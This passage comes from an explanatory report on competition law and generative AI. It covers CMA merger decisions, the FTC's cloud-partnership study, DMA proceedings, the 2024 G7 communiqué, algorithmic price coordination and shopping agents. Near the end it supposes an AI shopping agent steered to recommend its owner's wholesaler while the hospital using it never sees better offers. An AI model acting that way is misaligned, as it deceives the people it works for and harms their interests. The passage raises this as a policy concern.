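The ruling makes it harder, at least in the UK, to avoid merger review by hiring a company's staff instead of buying the company. It also creates uncertainty about which hires count as mergers. In Steptoe's *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA's Decision* (2024), the lawyer Ronan Scanlan objected that a vast number of companies might now have to assess whether their hiring amounts to a merger. Ordinary recruitment should rarely qualify, because the test depends on whether the team can continue an existing business, but a firm that hires ten specialists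 from one start-up may find it hard to tell whether it has met that test. ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff* describes a deal similar to Microsoft's, in which Amazon hired the chief executive and key employees of Adept and licensed its technology.

### What each legal tool can do

An authority can begin a **market study** without suspecting any firm of breaking the law, so studies are useful for problems that arise from costs or customer behaviour. But in many countries a study can end only in recommendations, and a government then has to pass legislation, which is rarely quick. Some authorities, including those of the UK, Germany, Greece and Mexico, have stronger market investigation powers and can impose changes without finding a breach. These investigations also take a long time, as the UK's work on cloud services has shown.

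In January 2024 the FTC ordered three cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon and Google's owner Alphabet) and two AI developers (OpenAI and Anthropic) to provide information for a study of three partnerships between them. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships, by the FTC's count. The FTC staff report, released in January 2025, found that the partnerships give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others may not be able to get. Because all three cloud companies also develop their own AI, they could use this information to improve competing models. The report also raised possible effects on access to computing and engineers, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025). Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive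 start-ups of what they need.

The report made previously private details public, but it did not change the terms of any partnership. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from it in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson became chair days later. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the report's significance under the new administration uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

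**Merger control** lets an authority block a deal, or allow it on conditions, before harm occurs. It applies only to deals that meet legal thresholds, which often depend on turnover. A start-up with an excellent model but no sales may fall below them, roughly as happened with OpenAI in Germany. A large firm could also buy such a start-up to shut it down, known as a "killer acquisition". Some countries have changed their thresholds to catch more of these deals.

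The other gap is that an investor may have enough influence over a company to soften competition but too little to count as having acquired it. The UK's low threshold of material influence narrows this gap but does not close it. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA reviewed five AI partnerships and decided that Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral did not meet the threshold. The campaign group Foxglove and the Mozilla Foundation have proposed a much stronger rule, under which the law would presume that mergers by the most powerful AI firms are illegal. May found it unclear whether such a reform was necessary, since authorities had only recently begun applying merger control to AI.

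**Abuse of dominance** rules apply to conduct, so they can cover a firm that hasn't acquired another company. The authority must prove that the firm dominates a market and has abused that position, for example by refusing to supply data, forcing customers to take two products together, or pricing below cost to drive out rivals. It can then fine the firm or order it to change its behaviour, perhaps by giving competitors access to data or computing. Such cases often take years, and in a new market it may also take years before it is clear that a firm is dominant.

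May points out that this second delay may disappear when a firm uses power from an older market. If an authority has already established that a company dominates search or office software, it does not have to prove dominance in AI before examining how the company bundles its assistant. In December 2025 the European Commission opened cases of this kind into Meta's terms for WhatsApp, which it feared would shut out rival AI chatbots, and into Google's use of publishers' content and YouTube videos for its AI services.

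Fines may not deter a firm in a growing market. A fine based on today's modest sales could be small compared with the profits from dominating the market for a decade, and the firm may keep its advantage after paying. The paper therefore stresses remedies that restore competition.

The OECD paper identifies no completed competition case about generative AI markets themselves, but it describes one that touched on them. In March 2024, France's Autorité de la concurrence fined Google €250 million for breaking four of seven commitments it had made in 2022 about its dealings with news publishers. Among other failings, Google had used content from publishers and press agencies to train the model behind Bard, its chatbot at the time, without telling them or giving them a technical way to opt out. The fine covered all the breaches, not only the use of content for AI. The authority did not need to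 show that Google dominated AI because it could rely on Google's existing commitments. This approach is available only where an earlier case has produced such commitments.

Competition law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, even if neither firm is dominant. The French delegation told the OECD hearing that authorities could examine partnerships under both this rule, Article 101 of the EU treaty, and the rule on dominance. Authorities can therefore investigate an exclusive supply contract even when merger control does not apply.

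**Ex-ante regulation** sets rules in advance for certain large firms. The best-known example is the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), under which the Commission designates "gatekeepers" for services such as search engines and operating systems. Gatekeepers must follow a list of obligations, and the Commission does not have to prove that their conduct has harmed competition. This avoids much of the delay of an abuse case, but the rules cover only the types of service listed in the Act.

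In May 2024, no digital competition regime such as the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) appeared to apply directly to generative AI. The DMA could still help AI developers indirectly, by requiring gatekeepers to let other products work with their systems and limiting how far they can favour their own products. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings under the DMA to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features its own AI uses, and how it must share search data with competitors. Some groups want to add foundation models to the DMA's list of core platform services. "Artificial intelligence, data and competition" cautioned that these laws were new and unproven, and that regulating a young market could discourage innovation.

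### Does existing law suffice?

BIAC told the OECD that it was premature to call the current rules inadequate. It argued that dominance, market power and foreclosure are flexible concepts that authorities can apply to AI as they have to other industries, and that a market's being new is no reason to lower the standard of proof. It also thought the comparison with earlier digital markets was weak, because social networks and online marketplaces connect groups of users who attract one another, whereas many AI firms simply sell a service to businesses. BIAC's members did not agree on everything, and some companies supported extending merger control to deals below the current thresholds.

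Greece doubted that the EU's abuse rules work in time. In its written contribution to the OECD, it also asked authorities to pay attention to minority stakes and purchases of small start-ups. At the hearing, it suggested quicker alternatives. For instance, firms could notify authorities of certain partnerships, or ask for a letter stating that the authority did not intend to act against a planned agreement. These measures would give authorities earlier information and firms more certainty, without requiring a new regulator.

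May leaves the question open, asking policy makers to consider whether abuse cases are fast and effective enough and whether merger control covers enough kinds of deal. The two Microsoft cases suggest that the answer depends on the part of the law in question. The Inflection decision supports BIAC's view, because the CMA applied an old definition to a new kind of deal without any change in the law. The OpenAI decision supports Greece's. The partnership fitted the CMA's concept of material influence, but the CMA could no longer use it because the deadline had passed before OpenAI had a product that anyone in Britain could buy. To avoid that problem, the CMA would have needed either a longer deadline or a reason to look closely at a $1 billion investment in a research company in 2019, rather than a broader definition of a merger.

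## The G7 competition statement under Italy's presidency

Germany, the UK and the European Commission each looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided, for different reasons, that they could not review the deal. AI firms sell across borders, so a single authority may lack the power to solve a problem, and several authorities acting separately may make incompatible demands. Authorities also need much the same expertise, which is expensive. In the OECD's 2024 paper, Richard May suggests working groups to exchange experience or, more radically, pooled budgets and shared access to specialists.

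The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum whose members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. The EU also takes part. Each year a different member holds the presidency and hosts the meetings. The G7 cannot make law, and the joint statements its members negotiate, known as communiqués, have no legal force. On 4 October 2024, under Italy's presidency, the members' competition authorities and policymakers adopted a communiqué on competition in AI.

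### From Tokyo to Rome

The G7 competition authorities began meeting about digital markets after an initiative by the French presidency in 2019, according to France's Autorité de la concurrence (2024). *Fostering AI Innovation and Competition* (Greco, 2024) describes how AI became part of this work. In April 2023 the authorities and policymakers formed a contact group to exchange information. At their Tokyo summit that November, they warned that established technology firms controlling important AI inputs or neighbouring markets might act anticompetitively. This is also a central concern of the OECD paper, which appeared six months later.

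In March 2024 the G7's digital ministers planned another summit in Rome, and a G7 working group on AI started early that year. On 14 June, the day after the OECD hearing on the May paper, the G7 leaders met in Apulia and encouraged the authorities to monitor the AI industry and "prevent adverse effects at an early stage". In July the EU, UK and US authorities issued their own joint statement, promising to use their powers against practices that could undermine fair competition in AI.

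Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), hosted the Rome summit in private on 3 and 4 October. According to the AGCM's *G7 Competition*, 35 delegates from governments and competition authorities attended. Canada's Competition Bureau (2024) lists nine G7 competition authorities: two from the US, one from each of the other six countries, and the European Commission's competition department.

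### Five concerns and six principles

The communiqué sets out five concerns about competition, which the Autorité's account of the summit lists as concentrated control of crucial inputs, barriers to entry, dominant firms at several levels of the value chain, partnerships between digital giants and innovative companies, and collusion through algorithms. The Bundeskartellamt's *G7 competition summit in Rome* also mentions that firms could extend their market power into adjacent markets.

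The six principles are fair competition, fair access and opportunity, choice, interoperability, innovation, and transparency and accountability. They resemble the principles that the UK's CMA proposed in 2023, six of which are listed in the OECD's May paper: access to inputs, diversity of business models, choice, flexibility to switch, fair dealing and transparency. Both lists describe a healthy market but do not explain how to judge whether a particular firm is keeping it healthy. "Fair access", for example, does not specify whether a cloud provider must sell scarce computing power to a rival developer, or at what price, so the answer still depends on each country's law.

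The delegates also discussed harm to copyright, consumer protection and privacy, which they thought could affect "the diversity of voices" and the reliability of information available to the public. They promised vigorous and timely enforcement, closer study of AI technology and business models, and more cross-border cooperation.

A statement without legal force can still be useful. May recommends that authorities publish their views of the sector because this warns firms that authorities will investigate breaches, encourages people with evidence to come forward, and reminds governments to consider competition when they regulate AI. A warning from nine authorities probably carries more weight than one from a single authority, but it will deter only firms that expect at least one of the nine to bring a case.

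### The OECD's part in the summit

The communiqué does not cite "Artificial intelligence, data and competition", and it mentions the OECD only as a forum for cooperation. The OECD took part in the Rome summit, but the note its staff wrote for the summit was on another subject.

The first day's discussion, on monitoring and enforcement, started from an AGCM paper that the Autorité describes as a summary of the authorities' discussions about AI over the year. The OECD's note prompted the second day's discussion of policy and regulation. The OECD's *Competition Policy in Digital Markets* examines recent antitrust cases against large platforms and the resulting remedies, then compares them with the newer rules that bind such firms in advance.

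Greco calls the OECD's technical support for the G7 crucial and gives as examples an inventory of digital market rules, an analysis of that inventory and a paper on digital mergers, all from 2023. "Artificial intelligence, data and competition" is not among these examples, but it lists the analysis of the inventory as a reference, so it drew on work that OECD staff had done for the G7.

May's paper could have influenced the communiqué informally, since the US, UK, French and EU delegations all spoke at the OECD hearing less than four months before the summit. But the similarities between the two texts are weak evidence of influence, because the G7 had already raised the same concerns in Tokyo and May relied heavily on reports by the CMA, which helped to adopt the communiqué.

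### Speculative risks and early action

May and the G7 authorities give much the same account of how a few firms could gain power over AI through scarce inputs, the reach of existing digital businesses, and partnerships. But May calls the risks speculative, while the authorities committed to acting before the risks become "entrenched or irreversible".

An authority could accept both positions, since it needs less certainty before acting when the harm would be hard to reverse. But it still needs some evidence, and the commitment to act early does not specify how much.

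Greco warns that premature intervention could stifle competition. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that the Commission generally considered large firms' investments in AI developers good for competition, but that exclusive rights could entrench a market position. An authority could therefore act early but narrowly, for example by challenging an exclusivity clause and not the investment.

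The texts probably differ partly because they had different purposes. May was preparing officials for a debate, in which doubts are useful. The G7 authorities were also addressing companies, and an authority that wants to deter misconduct has little reason to emphasise its doubts.

### When competition conflicts with other aims

More competition can help with problems that are not mainly about prices. If customers value privacy, a developer that protects their data can win business from one that does not. Competition also makes it harder for one company to gain great political influence. The G7 authorities emphasise these benefits, arguing that too little competition can worsen AI's risks to society.

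The OECD's May paper gives more attention to conflicts between competition and other policy goals. Developers under pressure from rivals may be more tempted to infringe copyright, and regulators may find it harder to check the ethics or accuracy of many developers than of a few. The communiqué also mentions races to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its standards for fear of losing business to firms that already have. For instance, a developer that wants to test a model for another month might release it now because a competitor is about to launch.

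Whether competition makes AI safer depends largely on who suffers from a fault and whether customers can detect it. A hospital that uses AI to help decide who gets a bed has good reason to leave a supplier whose model gives bad advice. It has much less reason to leave if the same model helps a stranger attack another company's computers, and it might never learn of the attack. Competition rewards a developer for preventing harm to its customers, but preventing harm to others may require regulation or legal liability.

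Open models make the conflict especially clear. They help new firms enter the market, but criminals can download them too, and the danger grows as the models become more capable. May expects calls to restrict such models and leaves the decision to governments. May thinks competition authorities should make sure governments know what they would lose by restricting these models, so that they impose only necessary restrictions.

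Developers' safety measures can raise a similar problem, as when Anthropic decided to release its Mythos models only to selected companies. An authority could accept the cybersecurity reason and still ask whether the selection was fair, or whether the restriction had outlasted the danger.

Regulation can also protect large firms by accident. May cites Thibault Schrepel's concern that the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act could make it harder for new firms to enter the market. May therefore wants competition to have a "voice in the room" when governments write such rules and when they fund their own AI models. Such funding might add a competitor to a concentrated market, but it might also favour a national company over better rivals.

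### Competition in markets that use AI

The May 2024 paper is mostly about the firms that supply AI, but a short chapter near the end covers the effects on industries that use it. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), by Ania Thiemann, is a detailed study of those effects.

Thiemann finds that AI can help small firms compete. It can do some of the work that once required a large skilled staff, and field experiments suggest that less experienced workers gain the most from it. This may reduce the minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm's average costs are about as low as they can get. For example, a three-person design studio might take on work that once needed ten people.

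The size of these benefits is uncertain. Thiemann cites estimates that AI will add between 0.07 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Over ten years, the lowest estimate would add less than 1% to output and the highest about 14%. Large firms may gain more than small ones because they can more easily afford to install AI and often have more data. May had raised the related concern that, if AI makes data more valuable, a lack of data could keep newcomers out of many ordinary industries. Thiemann adds that AI may make firms' products more alike, which would reduce choice even if the number of firms stayed the same.

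Collusion means competitors coordinating to keep prices high instead of undercutting one another. The G7 authorities list collusion through algorithms among their main concerns about AI. "Artificial intelligence, data and competition" mentions it only briefly, noting that the OECD's Competition Committee had discussed it in detail in June 2023.

An example with invented figures shows how fast pricing software could discourage price cuts. Two shops sell the same product for $10. Each unit costs them $6, and each shop sells 50 a day, earning $200. If one cuts its price to $9 and takes all 100 customers, it earns $300 a day until the other matches the cut, after which both earn $150. If the rival takes ten days to respond, the first shop earns an extra $1,000 in that time, which gives it a reason to cut. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the shop gains only about $4 and then earns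 $50 a day less than it did before the cut. Neither shop then has much reason to lower its price, even though they have never communicated.

This is difficult for competition law, which forbids agreements between competitors but usually allows a firm to respond sensibly to a rival's prices. An authority would have a clearer case if competing shops shared a pricing supplier that helped them coordinate. Lawyers call this a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. Even then, it may be unclear whether the shops, the supplier or both are liable. May notes that it can be hard to discover why an AI system chose a price, and that making the system easier to explain could make it less effective. Thiemann discusses audits and human oversight as ways to keep firms accountable.

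Pricing algorithms received more attention from the G7 under Canada's presidency in 2025. The G7 competition authorities' *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025) reports that several authorities were trying to understand the effects of these algorithms. The compendium updates a collection that the UK started during its 2021 presidency, and it describes national measures instead of setting new principles for AI. Canada's Competition Bureau opened a public consultation on pricing algorithms in June 2025, and the AGCM, under a law that lets it impose remedies, was studying how airlines use them.

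The Bureau was also investigating Kalibrate, which gives petrol stations pricing advice and information about their competitors. In July 2024, the Bureau obtained a court order to help it find out whether these services harm competition. The case concerns the kind of shared supplier that could become a hub, though the order does not mean Kalibrate broke the law.

**AI agents that shop for customers** could have the opposite effect on prices. May (2024) suggested that an agent could search the market for a consumer and reduce the influence of their biases. If the hospital used an agent to buy bandages, the agent could ask fifty wholesalers for a price, while a busy manager might ask only three. Wholesalers that had relied on customers not looking further would have to offer better terms.

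The hospital would also have to trust the agent. May's main doubt was about hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. The company behind the agent might also favour its own products. If it owned one of the fifty wholesalers, it could have the agent recommend that wholesaler, and the hospital might never see the better offers. May also warned that product recommendations could direct most customers to a few "superstar" products and reduce choice over time.

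By the end of 2025 the OECD's staff were also concerned with agentic AI, in which several agents divide up a task, use other software and work for long periods with little supervision. Thiemann warns that as cloud companies build such systems into their services, they may gain control over how other businesses reach customers. Thiemann recommends giving sellers fair visibility and making it easy for customers to switch agents. Easy switching matters most once an agent knows a customer's preferences, because a customer who cannot take that information elsewhere may stay with an agent that gives poor recommendations.

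### How authorities use AI themselves

Competition cases can involve enormous numbers of company documents. Some authorities had used software to search them long before ChatGPT, and May expected authorities to use generative AI for legal research and merger analysis too. It could also help an authority choose what to investigate. May imagined training a model on all of an authority's past cases, giving it access to complaints and the internet, and asking it which five markets to study next, but added that it would be foolish to follow the answer blindly.

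A hypothetical example supports this caution. Suppose 10 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel, a group of firms that secretly fix prices. An AI tool identifies 9 of the 10, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only about 15% of the flagged markets have a cartel. The tool would still be very useful, because investigators would have about 59 markets to examine instead of 1,000, but a flag would be poor evidence against any particular firm.

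May leaves open how courts would react if authorities relied heavily on AI to gather and analyse evidence. Data protection and copyright law might also limit what authorities can use, even if social media posts contain valuable clues. May thinks authorities should use AI to help their lawyers and economists, but not to replace human judgement.

The 2025 compendium reports that more authorities are creating specialist digital or data units, which increasingly develop their own tools. In Canada, data scientists, behavioural scientists and intelligence analysts from one branch of the Competition Bureau now help its case teams study matters such as pricing algorithms. May recommended a similar investment in skills, but wanted countries to share the expense because it may be hardest for authorities that already struggle to do their existing work within their budgets.
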